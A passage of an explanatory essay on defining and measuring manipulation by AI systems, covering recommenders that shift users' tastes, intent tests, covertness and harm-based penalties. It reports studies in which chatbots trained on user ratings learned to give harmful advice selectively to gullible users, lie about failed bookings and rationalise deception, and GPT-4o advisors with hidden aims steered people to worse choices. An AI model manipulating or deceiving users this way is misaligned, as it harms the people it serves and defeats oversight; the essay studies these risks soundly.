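| Trained on immediate clicks only | Ten documentaries | Ten documentaries | No |
| Tosses a coin while exploring | A random mix | A random mix | No |
| Follows a fixed rule to show outrage | Ten clips | Ten clips | No |

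The coin-tossing recommender and the fixed rule both change her tastes, but only the recommender trained on total clicks makes its recommendations because they change her tastes.

The recommender must have a chance to learn that the world is different. Once training has finished, its policy is frozen, so it will usually go on showing ten clips even after they have stopped working. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the agent in such cases is the policy together with the process that trained it. They treat a thermostat the same way. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would not adjust, but designers who knew about the change would have built it differently.

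Kenton and colleagues also applied the test to Everitt and colleagues' redesigned recommender, which is rewarded for the clicks that a model of the user predicts. If engineers fit that model to ordinary click logs, the logs include the effects of earlier recommendations on people's tastes. If those recommendations had changed nobody's tastes, the logs, the predictions and the recommender's choices could all have been different. The recommender therefore adapts to how people change, although the diagram shows no incentive to change them. Kenton and colleagues think Everitt's group probably had another way of building the model in mind, but the diagram doesn't specify which.

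### Testing intent from behaviour

Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of their definition that does not require knowing the system's utility function. The tester fixes an outcome and observes whether the system changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues prove that this test gives the same result as the original definition if the system behaves optimally under every such intervention and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

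One of their examples is CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. Other researchers had trained a system on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the system, it still carried on to the right-hand end, so it did not intend to collect the coin. A system trained with coins in many places did change its route.

Ward and colleagues also tried the method on the language model GPT-4. They told it to make the user say "banana", and it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. The hints stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted but continued when the user mentioned an apple. An auditor could similarly test a flattering chatbot by telling it that the user has already decided to renew her subscription and checking whether the flattery stops.

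Another test was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French into English. When the user named the explosive and said he already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Read literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until he named the explosive, or that the new wording may have made it put more weight on avoiding harm. Editing a prompt to fix one outcome can also change the model's understanding or priorities.

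### Acting as if pursuing an incentive

An early version of Carroll and colleagues' paper proposed that a system manipulates someone if it "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive" to change that person, intentionally and covertly. The published version replaced this definition with a survey of possible definitions. By then, others had adopted the earlier definition. For example, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) used it to suggest what the Act should mean by "purposefully manipulative" techniques.

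The words "as if" extend the definition to systems that have no incentive. Carroll and colleagues would count an untrained recommender with randomly chosen settings as manipulative if it happened to draw people covertly into watching more across many different situations. They would even count a lookup table, which only retrieves stored responses, if it did the same to everyone who used it. They think the table probably wouldn't qualify if it influenced one person in one situation and otherwise behaved randomly.

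Carroll and colleagues treat the last case differently because any behaviour is optimal for some objective. If the coin-tossing recommender shows two clips, then a documentary, then another clip, it has perfectly achieved the objective of showing exactly that sequence. To avoid finding intent everywhere, they suggest considering only objectives that describe the behaviour compactly. "Get as many clicks as possible" is a short description of what the planning recommender does with millions of users. A long run of coin tosses generally has no description much shorter than the full list of results.

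### Chatbots that treat susceptible users differently

Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated users' ratings, which provides a case to judge by this standard. They used four kinds of conversation: therapy-style talks, help with bookings, advice about risky actions and political questions, with 28 variants and about 128,000 opening prompts in all. After each round, they updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from individual replies marked good or bad. The same kinds of harmful behaviour emerged when they trained Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

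In the therapy-style conversations, the model learned to single out a susceptible 2% of users. The background text suggested that these "gameable" users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other users were independent-minded and, unlike the gameable ones, gave low ratings to responses that encouraged harmful wishes. After training, Williams and colleagues gave the model two user descriptions that differed only in character traits. It encouraged the gullible user and gave the independent one appropriate advice. Selective behaviour also emerged in a version of the experiment that never told the model that the gameable users were gullible.

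This selectivity is evidence of intent in the "as if" sense. A model that gave bad advice by chance, or that had simply become more agreeable, would have given it to both groups. This model gave it to the group where it earned good ratings, but not to the group where it would have earned bad ones. The comparison resembles the adaptation test because the same reply has different consequences in the two groups and the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

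Training may have linked certain cues to certain replies, so the model doesn't necessarily work out those consequences during a conversation. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only particular inputs trigger.

The result also does not show an intention to change what people want. Users in the therapy-style conversations already wanted to do something harmful and gave a good rating as soon as the chatbot approved, so it gained nothing by changing what they wanted. The conversations about risky actions are closer to preference change. In these, the user was undecided about something like trying smoking for the first time. If he went ahead, the simulation gave him a good experience, which could improve his later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users took the harmful action much more often. The better ratings in this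 case depended on changing the user's choice, but Williams and colleagues describe the set-up as unrealistic, and they tested selective targeting only in the therapy-style conversations.

Their attempts to prevent the harm provide further evidence. Adding safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a written set of principles or a five-point harm scale, and they tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples, but no method was clearly best. In the therapy-style and political conversations, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from learning to lie about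 failed bookings, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which also earned good ratings. An intention to obtain good ratings would lead to the same change, although here the training process adapted and not the finished model.

Williams and colleagues also asked a model trained with users of whom 10% were gameable to write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive users for their own good. It rarely expressed openly harmful motives. Although the model had been trained without written reasoning, its reasoning had shifted to support whatever training rewarded. This reasoning would be evidence of an intent to manipulate if it accurately reflected how the model chose its replies. Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion, because earlier research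 had found that such reasoning can misrepresent how a model reaches its answers.

### Disputes over the criterion

Most of these definitions refer to a system's world model and utility function, which outsiders can rarely access. Behavioural tests avoid this problem but require experiments. For a recommender, the adaptation test means retraining it in a simulation. Chatbots are easier to test because anyone can edit a prompt, but the results can be ambiguous, as the one with the explosive shows. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models meet their assumption of near-optimal behaviour. Carroll and colleagues suggest examining a model's internals or asking a language model about its goals. Asking may not reveal much, because the models in Williams and colleagues' experiment reliably explained away their harmful replies when asked to justify them.

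There is no agreement on how much evidence of planning is enough to establish intent. Under the behavioural definition, any system that changes its behaviour when a tester fixes an outcome may count as having intent, which covers a very broad range of systems. Suppose the retrained recommender switches to documentaries for 60% of users and keeps showing clips to the rest. An auditor could report that figure without deciding whether the system has intent, but a rule that prohibits intentional manipulation would still need a threshold.

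A deeper disagreement is whether intent to manipulate is necessary at all. As Carroll and colleagues report, the philosopher Marcia Baron argues that human manipulators need not be aware of any such intent. They need only intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how they achieve it. This criterion seems to fit a recommender that pursues clicks by any available means, but it is too broad, because it also fits every other recommender trained only on clicks, including one that gets more clicks by recommending algebra lessons. The reward in such a system doesn't distinguish acceptable means from unacceptable ones.

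Recklessness makes more sense as a charge against the company. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define degrees of blameworthiness separately from intent. An agent's blameworthiness increases with how much it believed its action raised the probability of the outcome compared with an alternative, and decreases if that alternative was costly. Suppose the company knows how viewers respond to outrage clips and lets the coin-tossing recommender run anyway. The user has about a 95% chance of seeing at least three outrage clips, which is enough to make her prefer them to documentaries. If she were shown only documentaries, the probability of that change would be zero. By this measure the company is highly blameworthy unless the alternative was costly, even though neither it nor the recommender intended to change her preferences.

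Talk of machine intent could give designers an excuse, but Carroll and colleagues explicitly reject that use of the concept, and say their notion of intent implies nothing about a system's moral status. The adaptation test also gives designers little excuse. For a recommender with a frozen policy, the agent that the test identifies includes the training process, and the company chose to train for total clicks over ten slots.

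## The view that manipulation is hidden influence

A recommender could have every kind of intent described above and still be open about it. Suppose the video service told users, in a notice over the first outrage clip, that people who watch a few usually come to want more, and that the company earns more when they do. The recommender's incentive and plan would be the same, but the user could close the app or decide that she wouldn't mind acquiring the taste. If she kept watching, few people would say the service had manipulated her.

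*Online Manipulation* (2019), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, treats secrecy as the main thing that separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion. It defines manipulation as influencing someone's decisions "intentionally and covertly", by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them (quoted in Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

The argument for this view rests on autonomy, a person's capacity to govern herself, which includes deciding which influences to accept. She can't consent to an influence she doesn't know about, and she may fail to resist it. Hidden influence therefore takes a decision away from her even when it leaves her better off. A robbery victim also loses control, but he knows who is forcing him and what he is giving up.

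The claim about consent is nearly true by definition, although people can consent in general terms. For example, someone might ask a language app to use whatever tricks will keep her practising, and then never notice any of them. The claim about resistance is a prediction that people will resist an unwanted influence better once they know about it. Researchers can test this, and the results so far are mixed.

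### Open manipulation and harmless secrets

Suppose the user tries to cancel her subscription, and the company tells her that her favourite presenter will be heartbroken. She knows the company wants her money and is trying to make her feel guilty, but she feels guilty anyway and stays. This seems manipulative, even though the company's influence isn't hidden.

The philosophers Robert Noggle and Michael Klenk have both objected that clear cases of manipulation are often not covert, according to the Cardiff University post *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024). The post also cites a 2021 study of dark patterns, which are interface designs that work against their users. The study's title includes the remark "I am definitely manipulated, even when I am aware of it".

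Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. In their view, an influence that a person is aware of is persuasion if the person agrees to it and coercion if not. Neither label fits the guilt message well, because the user never agreed to be made to feel guilty but can still use the cancel button, whereas coercion takes options away.

A defender of Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum could reply that although the user sees the message, how the company chose it is still hidden. The company may have tried forty messages on its customers and found that this one works best on people who watch alone at night. This reply saves the definition only if ignorance of the selection process is enough to make an influence covert.

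Noggle's own account doesn't require secrecy. He holds that a manipulator tries to get the victim to make a mistake, such as feeling guiltier than the situation warrants. This covers the guilt message if someone at the company wrote it for that purpose. But companies often choose designs by A/B testing, which shows two versions of a page to random groups of users and compares the results. As Cardiff University points out, the whole process can run automatically, so it may produce an exploitative page that nobody intended.

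Klenk instead defines manipulation as influence that is careless of the target's reasons. The manipulator uses a method because it works, without caring whether it shows the person a genuine reason to do what the manipulator wants. The guilt message counts as manipulation if the company kept it because it reduced cancellations, whether or not any presenter would be sad. This definition suits AI systems better than Noggle's because nobody has to intend that the target make a mistake. But like the recklessness criterion, it covers a recommender that gets its clicks from algebra lessons. Klenk could accept that result and say the student who learned algebra was lucky. An auditor who wanted to know which recommenders had done damage would still need another test.

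In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggests that manipulation is influence that fails to respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. Hidden influence is one common way of doing this, but the definition also covers open influence. Sunstein doesn't claim that it captures every case. The guilt message fits this definition if its purpose is to stop the user from thinking the decision through. It is difficult to decide what respect requires. A charity's photograph of a hungry child, like the guilt message, makes people feel guilty, but it also gives them a reason to donate.

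The opposite objection is that some hidden influence seems harmless. A maths app might slip in an easy problem after two hard ones so that students don't give up. Few students would notice, and few would mind if they found out. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum could deny that this is manipulation if the app exploits no weakness, but a tendency to give up after failing looks like a weakness. Carroll and colleagues give the real example of organ donor forms, where changing the default greatly increases registrations because people tend to leave defaults alone. Some would call this beneficial manipulation, while others would object that it bypasses deliberation.

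### What has to be hidden

The user of the video service might be unaware of the system's presence, its goal or its technique. She might think that an editor picks the videos. She might know that software picks them but think its goal is to please her. Or she might know that its goal is to get clicks, without realising that it picks the early videos to change her tastes.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that one account of what must be hidden will suit every context. If users need only be unaware of the technique, almost every recommender is covert, because hardly anyone knows how recommenders work. If users must be unaware of the system's presence, most chatbots can't manipulate anyone, because their users know they are talking to software.

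*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the goal, describing manipulation as covertly pursuing an objective that the user hasn't consented to and has no reason to suspect. This focus is practical because a company can state a goal in one sentence even if nobody can fully explain the technique. It also gives a sensible answer about the language app. On this definition, hidden tricks that keep the user practising aren't manipulation, because they serve a goal she chose, but the same tricks would count as manipulation if they were meant to sell her a premium plan.

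However, the guilt message is not manipulative under this version of the criterion, because its goal is obvious. "No reason to suspect" is also hard to apply. Most people know that companies want their money, but that general knowledge may not make them suspicious of a particular piece of advice.

### Asking people what they noticed

The simplest way to measure covertness is to ask people whether they noticed an attempt to influence them. Carroll and colleagues warn that the question itself can prompt a yes through acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with whatever a questioner suggests. People may also be wrong about how a system works, and researchers can't always correct them because even designers don't fully understand what their models have learned.

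In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced the risk of acquiescence by asking for general impressions and counting the people who mentioned ulterior motives unprompted. Their 233 participants each took advice from a chatbot on three hypothetical decisions. Some participants faced financial decisions, such as buying a fitness tracker, and others faced emotional ones, such as handling a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three inferior ones, such as a product that showed signs of an online scam or coping through self-blame. Participants rated every option out of ten before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

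The researchers built three advisors from GPT-4o and gave all of them the participant's personality traits. They told the neutral advisor to serve the user. The second advisor had a hidden aim. Its prompt promised 100 points for steering the user to one particular inferior option, 50 for either of the other two and none for the good one. The third advisor had the same hidden aim plus a list of established manipulation tactics, such as false urgency and guilt-tripping.

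| | Neutral advisor | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial decisions that shifted to an inferior option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional decisions that shifted to an inferior option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Called the advisor helpful (financial) | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Called the advisor helpful (emotional) | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive (financial) | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
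| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive (emotional) | 2.6% | 8.1% | 9.8% |

The shifts include moves from one inferior option to another. Both advisors with a hidden aim produced far more shifts than the neutral advisor, yet 126 of the 154 people who had used one of these two advisors (82%) called it helpful, compared with 73 of 79 (92%) for the neutral advisor. Only 23 of the 154 mentioned any sign of an ulterior motive.

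People can find an advisor helpful and still notice its influence. Of the 38 people who took financial advice from the advisor with a list of tactics, 30 called it helpful and 11 mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, so at least three did both. The tactics didn't produce more shifts. They may have made the influence easier to notice in financial decisions, but the difference in suspicion between the two misaligned advisors was not statistically significant.

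Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to drive harmful decisions. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because no participant dealt with an advisor that disclosed its aim. Even the advisor without the list of tactics was prompted to consider the user's vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. Some of the shifts may therefore be due to skilful persuasion that would have worked even if users had known the advisor's aim. An auditor also can't infer a hidden aim from a shift to an inferior option alone, since more than a quarter of financial decisions shifted that way with the neutral advisor, which had no hidden aim.

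PNAS published a version of the study in September 2026. Its title refers to "covertly misaligned AI advice", where the earlier title had "AI-driven manipulation" (Nonalgorithmic, *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful*, 2026). The new wording is safer because the researchers know what aim they gave the advisors, but whether the result counts as manipulation depends on the definition.

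### Testing whether people understand the system

Researchers can test whether people can predict or explain what the system does, instead of asking them what they noticed. Carroll and colleagues suggest using poor understanding as a proxy for covertness. Other researchers already use such tests to find out whether explanations of a model help people predict its behaviour. The tests have right and wrong answers, so a tendency to agree with the questioner matters less.

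But someone can predict a system well without understanding how it influences her. After a week, the user of the video service may be almost certain that the next item will be an outrage clip. If a researcher asks why, she may say that the service shows her what she likes. This is true, but it leaves out how she came to like outrage clips. Conversely, a student using the maths app may fail to predict the next exercise even though she fully understands that the app is designed to teach her algebra.

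A test of explanations also needs someone who knows the correct explanation. If a model has learned a technique its designers haven't discovered, the designers will mark a user's answer as complete even if it omits that technique.

### Comparing outcomes with and without disclosure

If an influence works because it is hidden, revealing it should weaken it. Researchers can test this by telling one group about the influence but not another, then comparing how much each group's preferences change. They don't have to rely on what people remember noticing.

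The main experiment of this kind builds on the work of Shen and colleagues, who had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain discuss an everyday question with GPT-4o, such as whether to start investing. Some versions of the chatbot had no hidden aim. Others had a harmful one, such as encouraging risky investments, or a prosocial one. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how true a related statement was, for example, that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. The study therefore measured beliefs, not preferences. Ratings moved an average of about 16 points, counting moves in either direction.

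Shen and colleagues also scored the conversations with nine automated measures of manipulation and persuasion based on earlier research. Only one, a general rating of persuasiveness, was significantly related to how far people's beliefs moved, and its correlation was only 0.14. Akbulut and colleagues found a similar mismatch between manipulative techniques and their effects. An auditor who looks for suspicious phrases in a transcript may therefore miss influence that works, or flag a conversation that did not change anyone's beliefs.

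In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) adapted the chatbot with harmful aims and built an interface, DISARM, that exposes what the chatbot is doing. They analysed results from 488 participants in the United States, of whom 238 used DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, the DISARM group saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. The interface tagged every reply that used a manipulative tactic, including those before the notice. Participants could open a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, how it might be affecting them and the hidden aim it might serve.

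Participants' beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. Participants with DISARM also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, with an average rating of 3.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.0 in the other group.

This is good evidence that disclosure can protect people. It is weaker evidence that the chatbot's influence depended on secrecy. DISARM repeatedly warned users that the chatbot was trying to manipulate them, which might make people resist an honest advisor too, and the study didn't include one for comparison. DISARM also revealed the chatbot's aims and techniques together, so the result doesn't show which of them has to be hidden for the manipulation to work. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the interface's components.

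People who knew about the manipulation didn't always resist it openly. Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages from participants with DISARM. About 40% contained no pushback, 28% argued with the substance of the advice and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. These figures understate the resistance that followed the warning, because they include messages sent before it appeared. Participants with DISARM were also less willing to act on the advice than the other group, but this gap was smaller than the gap in trust.

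A company couldn't easily add DISARM to someone else's chatbot. The interface got its labels from the chatbot itself, which had to choose a tactic and an aim before writing each reply. When two of the researchers tried to infer the labels from the text of 100 replies, they agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model hardly agreed with them at all. A chatbot that learned to manipulate from user ratings, like the one Williams and colleagues trained, might not have an explicit plan to disclose.

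Disclosure doesn't always help. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments, with more than 2,500 participants in all, that tested how a biased autocomplete tool affects people's views on issues such as the death penalty. People who wrote with the tool shifted their opinions towards its position without noticing. Neither warning them about the bias beforehand nor telling them afterwards stopped the shift. This may be because a general warning is weaker than DISARM's tags on individual replies, or because people find it harder to distrust an argument they helped write.

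These results create a problem for the argument from autonomy. Suppose two people use the tool, only one receives a clear warning, and their opinions move by the same amount. If manipulation must be covert, the tool manipulated only the person who had no warning, even though the warning didn't help the other person resist. The remaining difference is that the warned person had the chance to refuse the tool. That chance matters if she could easily have written without the tool, but much less if her employer requires it.

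### What users' reports can establish

A user knows best what she noticed and whether she minded, but her report is much weaker evidence of what the system was doing. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, one of the 39 people who took emotional advice from the neutral advisor mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. A few reports of suspicion therefore prove little unless an auditor knows how many people would suspect a neutral system.

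Even with that comparison, reports of an ulterior motive can be too rare to be useful. Of the 37 people who took emotional advice from an advisor with a hidden aim and no list of tactics, 3 mentioned an ulterior motive. An auditor would need roughly 260 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between that rate and the neutral advisor's at the usual 5% significance level. The difference in the two groups' decisions was clear with fewer than 40 people in each.

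A user's silence is even harder to interpret. A user who says nothing may not have been influenced, may not have noticed the influence, or may have noticed it and not thought it worth mentioning. A high satisfaction score doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

Reports are more informative when researchers collect them both before and after revealing the system's aim. Smith and colleagues did this at the end of their experiment. Both groups then rated the advice less favourably, and on three of five measures the ratings fell further among people who hadn't used DISARM. Their earlier approval had depended partly on not knowing what the chatbot was trying to do. An auditor could use the same method to measure how much of a product's popularity depends on secrecy, but only after learning the product's aim from another source.

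## The view that manipulation is a harmful shift, and penalties on such shifts

The coin-tossing recommender changes a viewer's tastes almost as much as the planning one does. If a taste for outrage makes her angrier and worse informed, she is harmed whether or not the recommender planned it, and a warning that she read and ignored wouldn't undo the damage. The case for judging influence by harm is that people worry about manipulation because of what happens to its victims, so a test should measure that. Carroll and colleagues (2023) call detecting and preventing harmful manipulation one of the main goals of characterising manipulation.

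The harm criterion also distinguishes the outrage clips from the algebra lessons, which the other criteria struggle to do. A recommender trained on total clicks has the same incentive to promote both, and the student may know as little about its methods as the viewer of the clips does, but the student ends up better off.

Harm can't be the whole definition of manipulation, since a dull film can waste someone's evening without manipulating him. An engineer might not mind that the definition is too broad, because a recommender that leaves its users worse off needs fixing whether or not it is manipulative.

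### Worse off than what?

On the most widely accepted philosophical account, an action harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned this account into a formula. Their opening example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but half of those killed by treatment 2 would have recovered without it. Treatment 2 therefore harms 10% of patients, while treatment 1 harms nobody.

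When the possible outcomes can be listed, the harm done by an action $a$ is

$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a}=y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

Here $x$ is the context, such as a patient's medical history, and $y$ is what actually happened. $\bar a$ is a default action, such as giving no treatment, and $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome it would have produced. $U$ is the person's own utility. For each outcome $y^*$ that the default might have produced, the formula takes how much better it would have been for her than $y$, weights that amount by its probability, and adds up the results. Taking the maximum with zero counts any outcome worse than $y$ as zero, so it can't offset the harm counted for the others.

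A designer can then subtract harm from utility, $V = U - \lambda h$, where $\lambda$ sets the extra weight on harm. If survival counts as 1 and $\lambda$ is 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 on average and treatment 2 scores 0.7. Such a penalty need not reduce the benefit much. Richens and colleagues found that, in a model of the drug aripiprazole fitted to clinical trials, a lower dose reduced harm by 90% and the treatment's effect by only 2%.

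They also prove that a system can't reliably avoid harm if its objective is computed only from what actually happened. After some change in the environment, the system will choose a needlessly harmful action, even if it retrains, provided that people care about outcomes and not just about which action the system takes. A recommender's click log records only what happened, so to measure harm, a company needs a causal model of what would have happened otherwise.

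The formula also needs a utility function for the user, which Richens and colleagues assume exists and stays fixed. Suppose the video service's default is ten documentaries, and an item's worth to the viewer is her chance of clicking it. Ten outrage clips are worth 3.0 by her original tastes and ten documentaries are worth 5.0, so the clips did 2.0 of harm. The clips are worth 9.0 by the tastes she ends up with and the documentaries are still worth 5.0, so the clips benefited her. The definition gives no way to choose between these answers, which differ only because her preferences changed.

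Later work applies the same comparison to whole populations, where some people can lose out even when the average improves. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a harm rate, the share of people who do worse under an action that is better on average, and a harm value, their expected loss. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) makes a similar comparison for travel recommendations by matching each simulated traveller with a run that has no recommender. A system that withheld advice when it was unsure of the benefit still harmed about 31% of travellers. One with better knowledge of their preferences harmed 27.8% and helped 53.4%. The matched run is possible only because the travellers are simulated, and the measure counts worse trips rather than changes in their preferences.

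### Harm to the way someone decides

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) defines manipulation for systems that communicate in text. The person must respond to the system's message in a way that benefits the system, for instance by raising its reward. Her response must also come about in at least one of three ways: the message bypassed her rational deliberation, she adopted a faulty mental state (a belief, desire or emotion), or she was under pressure because the system would penalize her for refusing. The definition doesn't require calculating whether anyone ended up worse off.

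The definition doesn't require intent. The benefit condition is meant to exclude random errors, which designers can't hope to eliminate, while still covering the systematic influence that a system's objective encourages. Engineers can usually check this condition because they know the objective.

The three routes cover a lot of innocent behaviour. A moving story plays on the reader's emotions, and many jokes and plot twists depend on a false belief that lasts until the reveal. If a chatbot writes a thriller with a plot twist and the reader gives it a thumbs-up, all the conditions hold. Kenton and colleagues (2021) raise this objection and suggest that some of these cases might be excluded if the system makes clear that it is providing entertainment. They also say they would rather know about all such behaviour, including the kind that benefits people. That is sensible for an alarm that a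 person will investigate, but less so for a training penalty, which would teach the chatbot to avoid harmless devices such as plot twists.

Carroll and colleagues (2023) treat the three routes as kinds of harm. The routes are better described as faults in how someone reaches a decision, since Kenton and colleagues (2021) say explicitly that the result need not be bad for that person. This makes the definition hard to apply to the viewer of outrage clips. Nobody threatened her, and the clips may have contained no falsehoods. The definition covers her case if her new taste is a faulty desire, but an auditor who could tell faulty desires from sound ones would have little need for the definition.

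The same paper suggests that human raters, perhaps people other than the user, could penalise manipulative language. Using a separate rater would remove a weakness in the training that Williams and colleagues simulated, where the susceptible users did the rating. Human rating wouldn't help much with recommenders, because a rater looking at one outrage clip can't see a shift in taste that appears only over many clips.

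### Forecasting a shift before deployment

Carroll and colleagues (2022) designed a penalty for gradual shifts of this kind. The method starts from records that a company already has, namely what its recommender offered each user and what she picked. To get from picks to preferences, it assumes a choice model, which is a rule for how often a person with given preferences picks each item:

$$P(x_t = x \mid s_t, u_t) \propto P(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta\, x^T u_t}$$

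The slate $s_t$ is the selection of items offered at step $t$, and $P(s_t = x)$ is the share of it made up of items of type $x$. As before, $u_t$ is the user's preferences and $x^T u_t$ is how much she values an item of type $x$. $\beta$ measures how consistently she picks what she values most. Suppose half of a slate is documentaries and half is outrage clips, she values documentaries 1 point more, and $\beta$ is 1. She will pick a documentary about 73% of the time. Anyone who assumes the rule holds can also infer the 1-point difference from the 73%.

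The company then trains a user model, a neural network that takes a person's history and estimates her preferences at the next step. Because nobody can check those estimates directly, the choice model converts them into a prediction of what she will pick, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match the recorded choices. The network thus learns from data how preferences change, whereas Krueger and his co-authors, and Kasirzadeh and Evans, had to specify the rules by hand in their simulations.

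With the user model, the company can test a new recommender before real people see it. The recommender offers a slate, the model simulates a pick, the pick is added to the history, and the cycle repeats. Averaging many such runs gives a forecast of how preferences would shift.

This is harder for existing users because earlier recommenders have already influenced them. Carroll and colleagues (2022) therefore train another network to infer a person's likely initial preferences from her later choices. A further network predicts how those preferences would have developed if she had used a different recommender from the start.

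### The distance and the penalty

A forecast doesn't show whether a shift is bad. Designers therefore list some "safe shifts" they are willing to trust, and the method treats large departures from the list as suspect, which avoids having to define bad shifts. The crudest safe shift is no change. A less crude one is the natural preference shift, which would ideally be how someone's tastes developed if she could take in all the available content and choose freely. No one can do that, so the method instead uses the tastes she would develop if a recommender picked content at random.

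The distance between the shift a recommender causes and a safe shift is

$$D = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}\left[(u_t^{\pi} - u_t^{\text{safe}})^T x_t^{\pi}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the recommender's policy, and the sum runs over every step $t$ of the session. $x_t^{\pi}$ is the item the user picks at step $t$ from what the recommender offers. $u_t^{\pi}$ represents her preferences at that step, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ represents the preferences she would have had under the safe shift. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over chance. The formula compares what the items she picked are worth under her actual preferences with what they would be worth under the safe-shift preferences. With her original tastes as the safe shift, the distance is 6.9 − 3.0 = 3.9 for ten outrage clips and zero for ten documentaries.

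The penalised objective is engagement minus $\nu_1$ times the distance from initial preferences, minus $\nu_2$ times the distance from the natural shift. Both distances contain engagement, so after collecting terms and rescaling, the recommender maximises

$$\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\left[(u_t^{\pi} + w_1 u_0 + w_2 u_t^{\text{rnd}})^T x_t^{\pi}\right]$$

All three terms value the same picks. The first values them at the user's current preferences $u_t^{\pi}$, which is ordinary engagement. The second values them at her initial preferences $u_0$, and the third at $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$, the preferences she would have after using the random recommender. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ are for the designers to choose. Carroll and colleagues (2022) set both to 1, which amounts to subtracting a third of each distance. (Their pseudocode adds the distance instead of subtracting it, apparently by mistake.)

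The weighted sum is a hedge, because nobody knows the right value to put on a preference shift. Using an ordinary engagement metric implicitly sets that value at zero.

### The simulation

Testing the method requires knowing people's true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues (2022) used simulated users and represented content and preferences as points on a circle. An item is worth 1 to a user if it lies where her preference does, 0 if it is 90° away and −1 if it is opposite. Users began with preferences near 130°. At each step they tended to adopt preferences they expected the feed to satisfy, and they expected future feeds to resemble the current one.

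The simulation also contained two attractor points, at 80° and 270°. Users whose tastes were near one of these points chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them, and this effect was much stronger at 270°. With the random recommender, users drifted towards 80°, but a recommender could get the most engagement by moving them to 270°. The experiment therefore had a built-in incentive to shift preferences, so its results don't show how common such incentives are.

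The data consisted of 10,000 simulated histories, each ten steps long. The user model trained on 7,500 of them. The recommenders in the table below trained directly on the simulated users, so they didn't depend on that model. The scores are session totals, averaged over 1,000 sessions.

| Picks valued at | Myopic, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
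| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement and concentrated users' tastes far from where they began. Its picks scored about zero when judged by users' initial preferences, because an item at 270° is worth −0.77 to a person who still prefers 130°. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly.

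With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept users much closer to both safe shifts. Its engagement fell 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is lower than even the unpenalised myopic recommender's. Carroll and colleagues (2022) describe this loss as slight, but it would be substantial for a company that depends on advertising.

The rise in the summed score from 6.33 to 16.05 is weak evidence that the penalty helped anyone. The penalised recommenders were trained to maximise that sum, so a high score mainly shows that the training worked. Plots of the users' preferences also look better under the penalty, but only in the sense that they are closer to the same two safe shifts. An independent test would need a measure that was not used in training, such as whether people were later glad of how their tastes had changed.

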